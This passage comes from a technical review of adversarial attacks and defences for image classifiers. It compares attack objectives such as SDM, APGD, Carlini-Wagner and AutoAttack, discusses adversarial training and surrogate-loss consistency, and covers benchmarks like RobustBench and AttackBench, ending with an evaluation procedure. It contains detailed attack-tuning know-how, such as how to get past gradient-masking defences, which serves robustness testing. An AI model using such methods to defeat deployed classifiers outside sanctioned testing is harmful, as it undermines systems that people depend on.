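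### What SDM gains

The main results are for attacks on ResNet-34 models with 500 steps and a budget of 8/255. The table gives percentage success rates on CIFAR-10 for models trained with plain adversarial training or one of three variants of it. APGD uses the cross-entropy (CE) loss.

| Training method | APGD | Carlini-Wagner | SDM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 57.28 | 56.28 | 58.79 | 58.70 |
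| MART | 49.37 | 53.70 | 54.43 | 55.10 |
| HAT | 47.66 | 50.63 | 52.92 | 53.24 |
| LOAT | 45.96 | 49.28 | 51.04 | 51.39 |

SDM beats APGD by 1.5 points on the model with plain adversarial training and by 5.1 to 5.3 points on the other three. On the MART model, Carlini-Wagner also beats APGD, by 4.33 points to SDM's 5.06, so most of SDM's lead there comes from using a margin and only 0.73 points come from its particular design. On the three models other than MART, SDM beats Carlini-Wagner by 1.8 to 2.5 points.

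The 2025 paper also tested APGD on DLR, which is a fairer comparison. Across five training methods, two datasets and two norms, SDM's average lead was 2.80 points over APGD on CE and 1.57 over APGD on DLR. For a WideResNet trained with MART on CIFAR-10, switching APGD from CE to DLR reduced SDM's lead under the $\ell_\infty$ budget from 5.54 points to 1.99. The 2026 paper leaves out the DLR version, which makes SDM's advantage over APGD look larger.

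SDM's success rate is on average 0.25 percentage points lower than AutoAttack's over eight models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but SDM needs only 15% to 20% as much computation. SDM's success rate is slightly higher on the two models with plain adversarial training. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only one model, Swin-L. AutoAttack reached 70.52% in about 112 hours, while SDM with 100 steps reached 70.31% in about three hours.

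SDM also needs few steps. On the MART model, it succeeds on 52.78% of images with ten steps, 54.21% with 20, 54.36% with 50 and 54.43% with 500, so a tester with limited compute loses little by stopping at 50. On the same model, ten steps of SDM succeed more often than 500 steps of APGD on CE. Sorting and other extra operations made each SDM step about 10% slower than a PGD step on CIFAR-10 and 2% slower on ImageNet.

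### Failures that remain

In their incidence study, Liu and colleagues ran SDM on the images that PGD missed and a reference attack broke. SDM failed on 160 of 1,769 such cases (9%) over the nine published comparisons. The reduction in failures ranges from 88% to 93% across the comparisons, slightly below the 90% to 95% they state.

This count includes only images that PGD missed, so it can't reveal images that PGD breaks and SDM misses. The separate overlap study suggests that such images are rare on an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-34, because SDM's lead over PGD there equals the share of images that only SDM breaks. The incidence study doesn't show how much of the reduction is due to DPDR. Running PGD on the probability margin over the same images would show how many of them PGD can break with a simple change of loss.

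The advantage disappears when the budget is large. The table gives success rates in per cent on the CIFAR-10 model with plain adversarial training.

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | APGD | SDM |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 31.81 | 33.21 |
| 8/255 | 57.28 | 58.79 |
| 12/255 | 79.79 | 80.16 |
| 16/255 | 92.93 | 92.63 |
| 20/255 | 98.27 | 97.92 |
| 24/255 | 99.60 | 99.46 |

APGD beats SDM at budgets of 16/255 and above, and on CIFAR-100 it leads by 0.02 points from 20/255. The text of the 2026 paper wrongly states that SDM is best at every budget. The reversal makes sense because a larger budget raises the highest CE loss above $\ln K$ on more images, and on those images the quality of the search matters more than the choice of loss. APGD uses adaptive steps and ten restarts, whereas SDM uses fixed steps and a single start.

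Liu and colleagues say SDM's main limitation is that the numbers of cycles, stages and steps have to be chosen. They chose them by trial, using some of the same datasets, networks and training methods as in the main evaluation, and say that a new architecture or dataset may need different settings. A poor choice seems to matter little in runs of at least 20 steps, where their three candidate settings differed by less than 0.2 points on average. At ten steps, the choice between two stages and five changed the success rate by 1.8 to 5.2 points.

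An attack can also learn its schedule. *DASH* (2026) combines several base attacks at each stage and learns how much weight to give each one. Training shifted weight away from Carlini-Wagner, largely because the version DASH uses has a zero gradient once the prediction is wrong. DASH is also designed to keep its changes hard to see and to defeat defences that clean the image, so its weights don't show which schedule is best for measuring robust accuracy.

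PMA and SDM both begin with CE steps and then switch to a loss based on probability differences. The 2026 paper on SDM includes no comparison with PMA, margin decomposition or MIFPE, and no independent replication appears to have been published by December 2026. The published results therefore don't show whether SDM's extra stages and repeated cycles find more adversarial examples than PMA's single switch does in the same number of steps.

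## What the attack objective does to adversarial training

Adversarial training lowers the CE loss on inputs that an attack generates, so the attack objective affects the trained model as well as its test results. An attack that maximises CE sometimes generates a high-loss input that is not adversarial, even though the budget also allows one that is.

In the CIFAR-10 example from Liu and colleagues, training on the failed input would raise the true class's logit with weight 0.70, lower class 6's with weight 0.20 and lower the other eight with a combined weight of 0.50. For the successful input, the weights would be 0.65, 0.57 and 0.08. Both updates favour the true class, but the second concentrates on lowering class 6, which the model confuses with the true class. The incidence of such failures on fully trained models was only about 2%, so few training images may be affected.

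Robey and colleagues argue that using CE for both the attack and the training "voids all guarantees" on the model's robustness. That is too strong. Because every adversarial example has a CE loss of at least $\ln 2$,

$$\text{share of images with an adversarial example} \;\leq\; \frac{\text{average of the highest CE within the budget}}{\ln 2}$$

If the average maximum loss is 0.2, at most 29% of the images have an adversarial example. The bound requires the true maximum, which PGD may not reach, and it is uninformative once the average reaches $\ln 2$.

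### Separate objectives for the attacker and the defender

Robey and colleagues propose that the defender keep minimising CE, which is an upper bound on the error after division by $\ln 2$, while the attacker maximises the logit margin:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{CE}(z(x+\eta^*), y)\right], \qquad \eta^* \in \arg\max_{\lVert\eta\rVert\leq\varepsilon}\; \max_{j\neq y}\,(z_j - z_y)$$

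Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and both logits are for the perturbed image. They call this a non-zero-sum game because the attacker and the defender no longer optimise the same quantity.

This formulation tightens the bound above. If an image has an adversarial example, its highest-margin perturbation is adversarial, so the CE there is at least $\ln 2$. The average CE at these perturbations, divided by $\ln 2$, is therefore also an upper bound on the share of vulnerable images. That average can't exceed the average of the maximum CE, and in the three-class linear model, the CE at the highest margin is below the maximum.

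The training algorithm, BETA-AT, runs the BETA attack on each training image and updates the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss on the resulting perturbed image.

A smoother variant trains on the perturbations for all the wrong classes and gives each a weight proportional to $e^{\mu m_j}$, where $m_j$ is its margin and $\mu$ is a positive constant. Robey and colleagues justify it by saying that the smoothed objective is a lower bound on the highest margin. The inequality actually runs the other way:

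$$\frac{1}{\mu}\ln\sum_{j\neq y} e^{\mu m_j} \;\geq\; \max_{j\neq y} m_j$$

If all the classes shared one perturbation and $\mu$ were 1, maximising the left-hand side would be the same as maximising CE. The variant avoids this because it gives each class its own perturbation, which maximises only that class's margin.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with a budget of 8/255 and tested both the best checkpoint of each, chosen on a held-out validation set, and the last. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Lowest" is the lowest accuracy under any of their five test attacks (FGSM, 10-step PGD, 40-step PGD, BETA and APGD).

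| Training method | Clean, best | APGD, best | APGD, last | Lowest, best | Lowest, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 | 44.36 | 42.62 | 43.64 | 39.45 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64 | 43.34 | 41.33 | 43.34 | 40.97 |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80 | 45.00 | 42.90 | 44.81 | 41.12 |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02 | 41.44 | 41.02 | 41.44 | 41.02 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 | 44.32 | 44.12 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
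| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 | 45.27 | 45.25 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

Under APGD, PGD training and ten-step BETA training have equal robust accuracy at the best checkpoint, but BETA training is 1.5 points higher at the last checkpoint. Its clean accuracy is also 1.7 points higher at the best checkpoint. More BETA steps raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy.

APGD is normally a stronger attack than plain ten-step PGD, but it leaves higher accuracy on the last checkpoints from PGD training (42.62% against 39.90%) and MART (42.90% against 41.12%). APGD may have had too few steps, or the code may have returned the highest-loss step and discarded adversarial examples found earlier. Every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, so the lowest figure for each checkpoint is the most informative. By these lowest figures, BETA training leads PGD training by 0.7 points at the best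 checkpoint and 4.7 at the last, so the APGD figures understate its advantage.

BETA training takes much more computation than PGD training because it attacks every wrong class. On CIFAR-10, ten steps for each of nine classes plus one weight update take 91 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 11 for ten-step PGD training. BETA training would take 991 passes with 100 classes and 9,991 with 1,000. A developer who keeps the best PGD checkpoint gets nearly the same robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about an eighth of the computation. Attacking only the three leading wrong classes would reduce BETA training to 31 passes, but might weaken it.

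Adversarial training can fail badly when the training attack is weak, as it did for a model that Robey and colleagues trained with FGSM. At its best checkpoint, the model had 94.26% accuracy under FGSM and 81.96% on clean images, so the attack was making images easier to classify. At the last checkpoint, its accuracy was 1.49% under ten-step PGD and zero under APGD. The training attack took a single step on the cross-entropy (CE) loss, and PGD training on the same loss did not collapse, so the main fault was in the single-step search rather than the loss.

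### Does cross-entropy cause robust overfitting?

The gap between the best and last checkpoints reflects robust overfitting. Accuracy on attacked test images peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate, here at epoch 100, and then falls as training continues. Robey and colleagues attribute this fall to the mismatch between CE and the classification error, because their BETA-trained models show almost none of it.

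The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that BETA training largely avoided robust overfitting for one architecture on one dataset. BETA training differs from PGD training in more than the objective, since it runs nine attacks on each image instead of one and uses a standard optimiser instead of sign steps. This more thorough attack may make the training images harder to fit, which could also reduce overfitting. Two controls would help to separate the effect of the objective from that of the stronger attack: PGD training on CE with nine restarts per image, and PGD training on the logit margin with a single run.

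The mismatch may contribute, but it also cannot by itself explain why the harm appears after the learning rate drops. The attack maximises CE throughout training, yet robust accuracy rises for about 100 epochs before it falls. TRADES also loses 2.4 points between its two checkpoints by the lowest figures, although its training attack maximises a divergence between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed images instead of CE. Robust overfitting therefore does not require an attack that maximises CE.

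### When lowering the worst-case loss lowers the worst-case error

Other theoretical work assumes a perfect attack and concerns whether minimising the worst-case surrogate loss also minimises the worst-case error. A surrogate loss is adversarially consistent if this holds in the limit for every data distribution. Calibration is the corresponding property at a single input and is easier to check.

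Most of this work covers two classes, with labels $y = \pm 1$ and a classifier that predicts the sign of a score $f(x)$. The loss is $\phi(\alpha)$, where $\alpha = y f(x)$ is positive for a correct prediction. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, proved that a continuous loss that never increases with $\alpha$ and falls to zero is adversarially consistent exactly when

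$$\inf_\alpha \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\phi(\alpha) + \phi(-\alpha)\right) < \phi(0)$$

The left-hand side is the lowest expected loss at an input where both labels are equally likely. The condition requires some nonzero score to have a lower expected loss there than a score of 0. A score of 0 puts the input on the decision boundary, where a tiny change to the input can flip the prediction.

| Loss | Formula | Value at 0 | Lowest expected loss | Consistent? |
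|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class CE | $\ln(1+e^{-\alpha})$ | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{\alpha})$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1 | $1/(1+e^{\alpha-1})$ | 0.731 | 0.5 | yes |
| $\rho$-margin | $\min(1, \max(1-\alpha/\rho, 0))$ | 1 | 0.5 | yes |

No convex loss can pass, because for such a loss the average of $\phi(\alpha)$ and $\phi(-\alpha)$ is never below $\phi(0)$.

Frank and Niles-Weed demonstrate the failure with two classes that have the same uniform distribution on a ball, and a budget large enough to move any point to any other. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a worst-case error of 50%, the best possible. A classifier with a score of 0.01 at the centre and −0.01 everywhere else has a worst-case error of 100%, because the attacker can move every input to a point where the score has the wrong sign. Yet its worst-case CE is only 0.698, against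 a minimum of 0.693, and it approaches the minimum as the scores shrink towards zero.

### Where the theorists disagree

*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) proved that no convex loss is calibrated for linear models. In one of its illustrations, a linear classifier trained with a convex hinge loss left 10.4% of the points within 0.1 of the decision boundary, compared with 1.2% for a non-convex ramp loss. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) gave a counterexample to the earlier paper's claim that calibration guarantees consistency, and Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim in a corrigendum.

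The result against convex losses still holds. Awasthi and colleagues extended it to other models, including one-layer neural networks, although Robey and colleagues describe them as challenging it. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for the set of all measurable classifiers.

Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, object to the earlier papers' definition of error, which counts a score of exactly 0 as wrong for both labels. If a single input has each label half the time, every convex loss has a minimum at a score of 0, where the error under that definition is 100%, although 50% is achievable, so convex losses would fail even without an attacker. Meunier and colleagues instead break ties in favour of one class and still find that no convex loss is calibrated, so this result does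 not depend on the earlier definition.

Published results conflict more sharply on whether any loss is consistent. Awasthi and colleagues state that no continuous loss is consistent without assumptions about the data, whereas Frank and Niles-Weed prove that the $\rho$-margin loss is. The results are most likely compatible because they cover different sets of classifiers. Awasthi and colleagues mainly study restricted families such as linear models, while Frank and Niles-Weed allow any measurable function.

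How much this matters in practice depends on the data. Meunier and colleagues prove that if some classifier has zero worst-case error, any loss that is calibrated in ordinary classification, including two-class CE, is also adversarially consistent. Changes of 8/255 rarely alter what a person sees in a photograph, so image benchmarks may come close to meeting this condition. Bao and colleagues found a related exception for linear models, where convex losses can be calibrated if the probability of each label stays away from one half.

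Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, calls the distributions on which convex losses fail "rather atypical". For data with a probability density, these losses are consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is unique, apart from differences that don't affect worst-case error. Frank also shows that when zero worst-case error is possible, the excess error is at most the excess loss divided by $\phi(0)$. For two-class CE, $\phi(0)$ is $\ln 2$, which gives the same bound as the argument about adversarial examples above.

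### Why these theorems do not rank attacks

The equivalence of CE and the margin with two classes extends to any loss that never increases with $\alpha$, as Awasthi and colleagues note:

$$\sup_{x'} \phi(y f(x')) = \phi\left(\inf_{x'} y f(x')\right)$$

The perturbation that minimises $y f(x')$ therefore maximises every such loss, whether or not the loss is consistent. So the inconsistency in these theorems and the existence of high-loss non-adversarial examples have different causes.

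With two classes, BETA training minimises the same quantity as ordinary adversarial training, so it fails on the same distributions and does not make CE consistent. Any theoretical advantage of separating the objectives has to come from problems with three or more classes.

### A floor under the worst-case loss

In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, García Trillos and García Trillos (2025) calculate the lowest worst-case loss that any classifier could achieve on given data. Their method works for any number of classes and for convex losses such as cross-entropy, whereas earlier methods of this kind covered only the 0-1 loss.

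If the attacker can move two images with different labels to the same point, the classifier must give them the same probabilities there, and their average CE cannot be below $\ln 2$. For three images from three classes that can all be moved to the same point, the minimum is $\ln 3$. Finding the combined lower bound for a finite dataset is a convex optimisation problem. Considering only conflicts among small groups of classes takes less computation and still gives a valid bound, though it may be lower.

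A developer can compare this minimum with a network's loss to see how much room for improvement remains. The developer could also use it to detect a failed search. If an attack's average CE on the same images is below the minimum, the attack has missed the highest loss on at least some of them. This check can't detect a failed search on images too far apart for the attacker to bring together, because their minimum is zero.

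### Training with a margin loss

A defender can also replace CE. *A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss* (Spratling and Schütt, 2025) starts from the same ranking problem that affects attacks. In its four-class example, the first class is the true one.

| Logits | Prediction | CE | High error margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | correct | 1.04 | 0.00 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.0, −0.1 | correct | 1.02 | 0.45 |
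| 0.6, 0.5, 0.0, −0.7 | correct | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.0, −3.5 | wrong | 0.98 | 0.77 |

Cross-entropy (CE) can fall even as the prediction gets worse, because lowering the score of a class that already trails can reduce the loss more than a rival class's rising score increases it. The high error margin (HEM) loss assigns an error to each wrong class whose score comes within a set margin of the true class's score. It then averages only the errors that are at least as large as the mean, so the many classes with no error don't pull the average down. Once the true class leads every other class by the full margin, the loss is zero and training on that image stops.

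Spratling and Schütt compared HEM with CE on five image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, using three architectures for each. They did not use adversarial training, and robust accuracy was low with every loss. HEM's advantage was in detection. When models could reject inputs on which their confidence was low, HEM models more often classified an AutoAttack input correctly or rejected it when the prediction was wrong. Average clean accuracy was about one point lower with HEM than with CE. The attacks were not designed to get past the rejection rule, so an attacker who also raised the model's confidence in the wrong class would probably reduce HEM's advantage.

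## Combining attacks, and what they still miss

No single objective gives the lowest robust accuracy on every model, and attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images. Evaluators therefore run several attacks and count an image as broken if any of them succeeds. If $S_a$ is the set of images that the model still classifies correctly after attack $a$, and there are $N$ test images, robust accuracy under $n$ attacks is

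$$\frac{\lvert S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_n \rvert}{N}$$

Robust accuracy against the combined attacks is never higher than against the strongest single attack, and is often lower. In the overlap study by Liu and colleagues, for example, adding Carlini-Wagner to PGD lowered it by 1.57 points.

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, so an extra attack can only bring it closer to the true value. Averaging over attacks would reward a model for resisting weak ones, a fault that *RobustBench* points out in DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark. Models with random components need a different rule, because enough attempts will produce a wrong prediction by chance. For these models, Croce and Hein choose the attack that does best on each image, averaged over five runs.

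### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks with the same settings on every model, so a developer cannot weaken the test by choosing poor ones:

- APGD on CE, with one run of 100 steps;
- APGD on the targeted DLR loss, with 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes;
- FAB, also with 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes;
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries to the model.

The total is at most 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries without gradients. Xie and colleagues give 4,900 steps, which doesn't match these settings.

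FAB succeeds if the smallest adversarial change it finds fits within the budget. Its targeted version treats the boundary between the true class and one wrong class as flat, so the computation per run doesn't grow with the number of classes. It uses the gradients of the logits and often works on models whose CE gradient is useless. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that improve its objective, so a defence can't stop it merely by making the gradients uninformative.

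The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for five of the models that Croce and Hein tested. The first four are CIFAR-10 models and the last is an MNIST model.

| Training method or defence | APGD on CE | Targeted APGD | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
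| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Training for verifiable robustness | 95.32 | 94.88 | 96.84 | 93.97 | 93.96 |

Each attack does poorly on at least one of these models. FAB breaks no images on the k-winners-take-all model, where Square does best. Across all the deterministic models, APGD on CE trailed the best of the four attacks by 89 points at worst, Square by 70, FAB by 59 and targeted APGD by less than 12.

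Targeted APGD is the safest choice for a tester who can run only one of the four attacks. The other three together lowered its result by at most 0.03 points on 13 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, and by 0.07 to 4.26 points on the other 12. The CE run matters most for models with random components, where it did better than DLR.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and on nine settings with random components. For 48 of the 49 models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the other model, the original evaluation was 0.03 points lower, but it used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps. Robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points in seven of the nine randomised settings.

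Some of these reductions came from a better search rather than a new objective. APGD on CE alone gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported on 21 of the 49 models, while targeted APGD did so on 45. On at least 24 models, targeted APGD found an overestimate that APGD on CE missed. A few small differences may be sampling error, because some papers tested only part of the test set.

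The re-evaluation also changed the ranking of the models. One defence, adversarial interpolation training, had a reported robust accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 47.04% for the older model by Mądry and colleagues. Its accuracy fell to 36.45% under AutoAttack, below the older model's 44.04%.

### What a larger ensemble adds

Xie and colleagues looked for a faster combination by adding one attack at a time to PMA, their two-stage attack on the probability margin. On ten CIFAR-10 models, adding a CE attack lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.03 points, probably because PMA already begins with steps equivalent to CE. Adding targeted APGD lowered it most, by up to 0.52 points. On all 29 models they tested, PMA with targeted APGD gave a robust accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points lower than AutoAttack did, in about 25% of the time.

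Combining PMA with 16 other attacks lowered robust accuracy on the ten CIFAR-10 models by 0.07 to 0.99 points relative to AutoAttack. The largest reduction was for a classifier that mixes the outputs of two networks. On the other nine models, the reduction was at most 0.18 points, or 18 of the 10,000 test images, and PMA combined with only targeted APGD came within 0.08 points of the full ensemble.

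The last 12 attacks that Xie and colleagues added broke no further images on one of those nine models, but they broke another 51 on the mixed classifier. The mixed classifier's robust accuracy might well fall further with more attacks.

Robust accuracy can stop falling as attacks are added even if some of the surviving images are vulnerable, because attacks tend to fail on the same images. In the overlap study, PGD missed about 3% of the images that Carlini-Wagner broke. If the two attacks failed independently, the vulnerable images that both missed would make up less than 0.1% of the test set, but AutoAttack broke at least another 0.58% on the same model. The 17 attacks in the larger ensemble all use gradients, and many differ only in their loss or step-size rule, so their failures are probably correlated too.

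### Why no ensemble proves robustness

To prove that an image has no adversarial example, a tester must show that the logit margin $m$ stays negative for every permitted input:

$$m(x') < 0 \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert_p \leq \varepsilon$$

An attack checks only the inputs it visits, while a verifier calculates a bound on the margin over the whole region. Croce and colleagues note that exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Faster verifiers use looser bounds, which often greatly underestimate robust accuracy, especially for networks not trained with verification in mind.

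Where a useful verified bound exists, the true robust accuracy lies between that bound and the attack result. For the MNIST model in the last row of the table above, the verified bound is 93.32% and AutoAttack gives 93.96%, which leaves 64 test images undecided. The RobustBench ranking lists a small CIFAR-10 network with a verified bound of 32.24% and an AutoAttack result of 32.64%, which leaves 40 undecided. This small gap comes with a large loss of accuracy, since the network correctly classifies only 44.73% of unmodified images.

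In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks with adversarial examples that standard attacks miss. For each chosen input, they picked a random perturbation within the budget and trained the network to misclassify the result, while using adversarial training to make the network resist attacks elsewhere. They limited how far the wrong class could lead at the planted example, because a large lead made the example easier for attacks to find. They then discarded every case in which a stronger attack found an adversarial example, which left 206 hidden examples in 26 networks. These cases show that an image can survive strong attacks and still have an adversarial example, but the count doesn't measure how common such examples are in ordinary models, because the cases were selected for this property.

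These networks are meant to test verifiers, which can also be wrong. A verifier that declares one of the planted cases robust must contain an error, and Zhou and colleagues found bugs in three well-known verifiers this way. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes an annual contest for verifiers that included a version of the benchmark.

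### What RobustBench requires and reports

Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench with AutoAttack as the standard test. They accept only models that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input and don't solve an optimisation problem while classifying an image. Defences that break these rules often stop standard attacks without making the model much more robust. Developers must also provide a public paper and the trained model, although the organisers may temporarily list an entry without the model as unverified.

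The software prints a warning if Square Attack, run after the gradient-based attacks, lowers robust accuracy by more than another 0.2 points. The k-winners-take-all model prompted this warning. Running Square Attack on that model with 30 restarts instead of one lowered robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

The ranking lists the AutoAttack result next to the lowest known result from any attack. The difference matters most for entries that modify an existing robust model. The table compares four of these entries with the models they started from, using RobustBench figures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in per cent. MeanSparse is an operation added to a network after training.

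| Modification | AutoAttack, original model | AutoAttack, modified model | Lowest known, original model | Lowest known, modified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.71 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 71.07 | 68.94 |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.58 | 71.28 | 66.56 | 64.20 |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.66 | 42.25 |

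Every modification appears to improve robustness by 1 to 5 points under AutoAttack, but the lowest known figures show each one making the model slightly less robust. The evaluators who found those figures adapted their attacks to the defence. For MeanSparse, they ran APGD but replaced the added operation with a smoother one when computing gradients. For the neural ODE model, they attacked the original network and tried the resulting images on the modified one. Changing only the loss may not have been enough in either case.

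The ranking marks the k-winners-take-all and neural ODE results as potentially unreliable but not the MeanSparse ones, so a missing warning is weak evidence that AutoAttack's figure is accurate. The column of lowest known results is also incomplete, since it lists 68.06% for the mixed classifier although Xie and colleagues got a lower result, 67.07%, with their 17 attacks.

### AttackBench and faults in attack code

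*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ranks attacks, whereas RobustBench ranks models. It tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Its software keeps the best adversarial example from the whole run, even if the attack's own code returns only the last input.

For each attack they plot robust accuracy against the perturbation budget and measure the area $A$ under the curve. A stronger attack gives a smaller area. The attack's score on a model is

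$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

where $\rho$ is the accuracy on unmodified images, $A^*$ is the area obtained from the best result of any attack on each image, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which those best results leave no image correctly classified. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the best known result on every image. No attack averaged 100%. Under $\ell_\infty$ budgets, targeted APGD had the highest averages, at 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. The score can't reveal an adversarial example that all the attacks miss.

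Different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different scores. On ImageNet with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, APGD scored 39.1% in the original code and 97% in AdvLib. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used CE and AdvLib used DLR by default. The difference in loss is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the two versions scored about the same on CIFAR-10, and CE did better than DLR on most of the ImageNet models that Xie and colleagues tested.

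In another case, APGD's score on CIFAR-10 under an $\ell_1$ budget fell from 90.9% to 26% in the ART library. ART's version used five random starts instead of one and ran out of passes before trying smaller perturbations. With more passes it would probably have scored better. In a later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to check an attack's code before relying on its results.

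### When more steps change the order of models

In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (September 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues studied how comparisons between models change when the attack gets more steps. "Budget" here means the number of steps and restarts. The permitted perturbation stays the same. They tested 42 pretrained image models, each with a new final layer trained on 100 ImageNet classes. One of them, ViT-B/16, kept 60.1% of its correct predictions under ten PGD steps but only 8.4% under 200. Another, DINO ViT-S/16, lost 2.0 points from the same increase in steps.

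Running the longer attack on every model took 41 GPU-hours instead of about two, so they looked for a warning sign in the short run. For each correctly classified image, let

- $M$ be the true class's lead in logits over its closest rival;
- $L$ be the largest drop in that lead that a linear approximation predicts within the permitted perturbation;
- $D_1$ be the drop that a single full-size step achieves;
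- $D_k$ be the largest drop achieved by that single step or by PGD with $k$ steps.

They define

$$\lambda = \frac{M}{L}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{L - D_1}{L}, \qquad \rho_k = \frac{D_k - D_1}{L}$$

so that the lead remaining after the attack, divided by $L$, is $\lambda + \kappa - 1 - \rho_k$. Only $\rho_k$, which they call drift, depends on the number of steps. Suppose the lead is 3, the predicted drop is 2, one step achieves 1.5 and ten steps achieve 2.8. The image survives with a lead of 0.2, and its drift is 0.65. A high drift means that the repeated steps found much more than the single step did, which suggests that further steps may find more still.

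Across the 42 models, median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the accuracy lost between ten and 200 steps, while the share of images that survived ten steps had almost none (−0.006). Seventeen models lost at least 20 points between ten and 200 steps. These included all 11 models with the highest drift, but only five of the 11 chosen by survival rate, about as many as a random choice would catch. The correlation with drift was 0.833 in a separate check using APGD on CE, so it isn't specific to the margin objective.

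Most of the 42 models had no adversarial training, and the permitted perturbations were very small. In a separate comparison, four adversarially trained models lost no accuracy when the attack went from ten to 200 steps, because the correct class's lead was far larger than the attack could overcome. Huang and colleagues therefore give a good way to decide which undefended models need a longer test, but little evidence about drift in robust models at 8/255.

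### An evaluation procedure

These results, together with the comparisons of losses, suggest the following procedure for a deterministic classifier.

1. **Record the prediction at every step.** Keep a misclassified input if the run finds one, and separately keep the input with the highest loss. This prevents the choice of returned step from hiding a success.
2. **Compare CE with a margin loss.** Give both the same starting points, number of steps and step-size rule. If the margin loss breaks many more images, check the size of the logits and whether the CE gradient contains zeros.
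3. **Target wrong classes separately.** Nine classes are enough to cover every rival on CIFAR-10. With more classes, rank the targets by how easily a perturbation can reach them as well as by their logits.
4. **Vary the scale of the logits.** Repeat the CE run with the logits both multiplied and divided by 10 and by 100, or use MIFPE. Rescaling doesn't change the predictions, so a success at any scale counts.
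5. **Add an attack without gradients.** If it breaks images that all the others miss, design an attack for that particular defence. Do the same if the defence adds an operation that could distort gradients, even if this check finds nothing.
6. **Increase the steps and restarts** until the number of broken images stops changing.
7. **Inspect the images on which attacks disagree.** Compare the CE loss of the failed input with that of the successful one. If the failed input has the lower loss, try more steps or restarts first. If it has the higher loss, try a different objective first.

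The last check requires running every attack on every image in at least a sample of the test set. AutoAttack normally runs each attack only on the images that the previous attacks failed to break. This saves time without changing the final count, but it doesn't show how many images only one attack can break.
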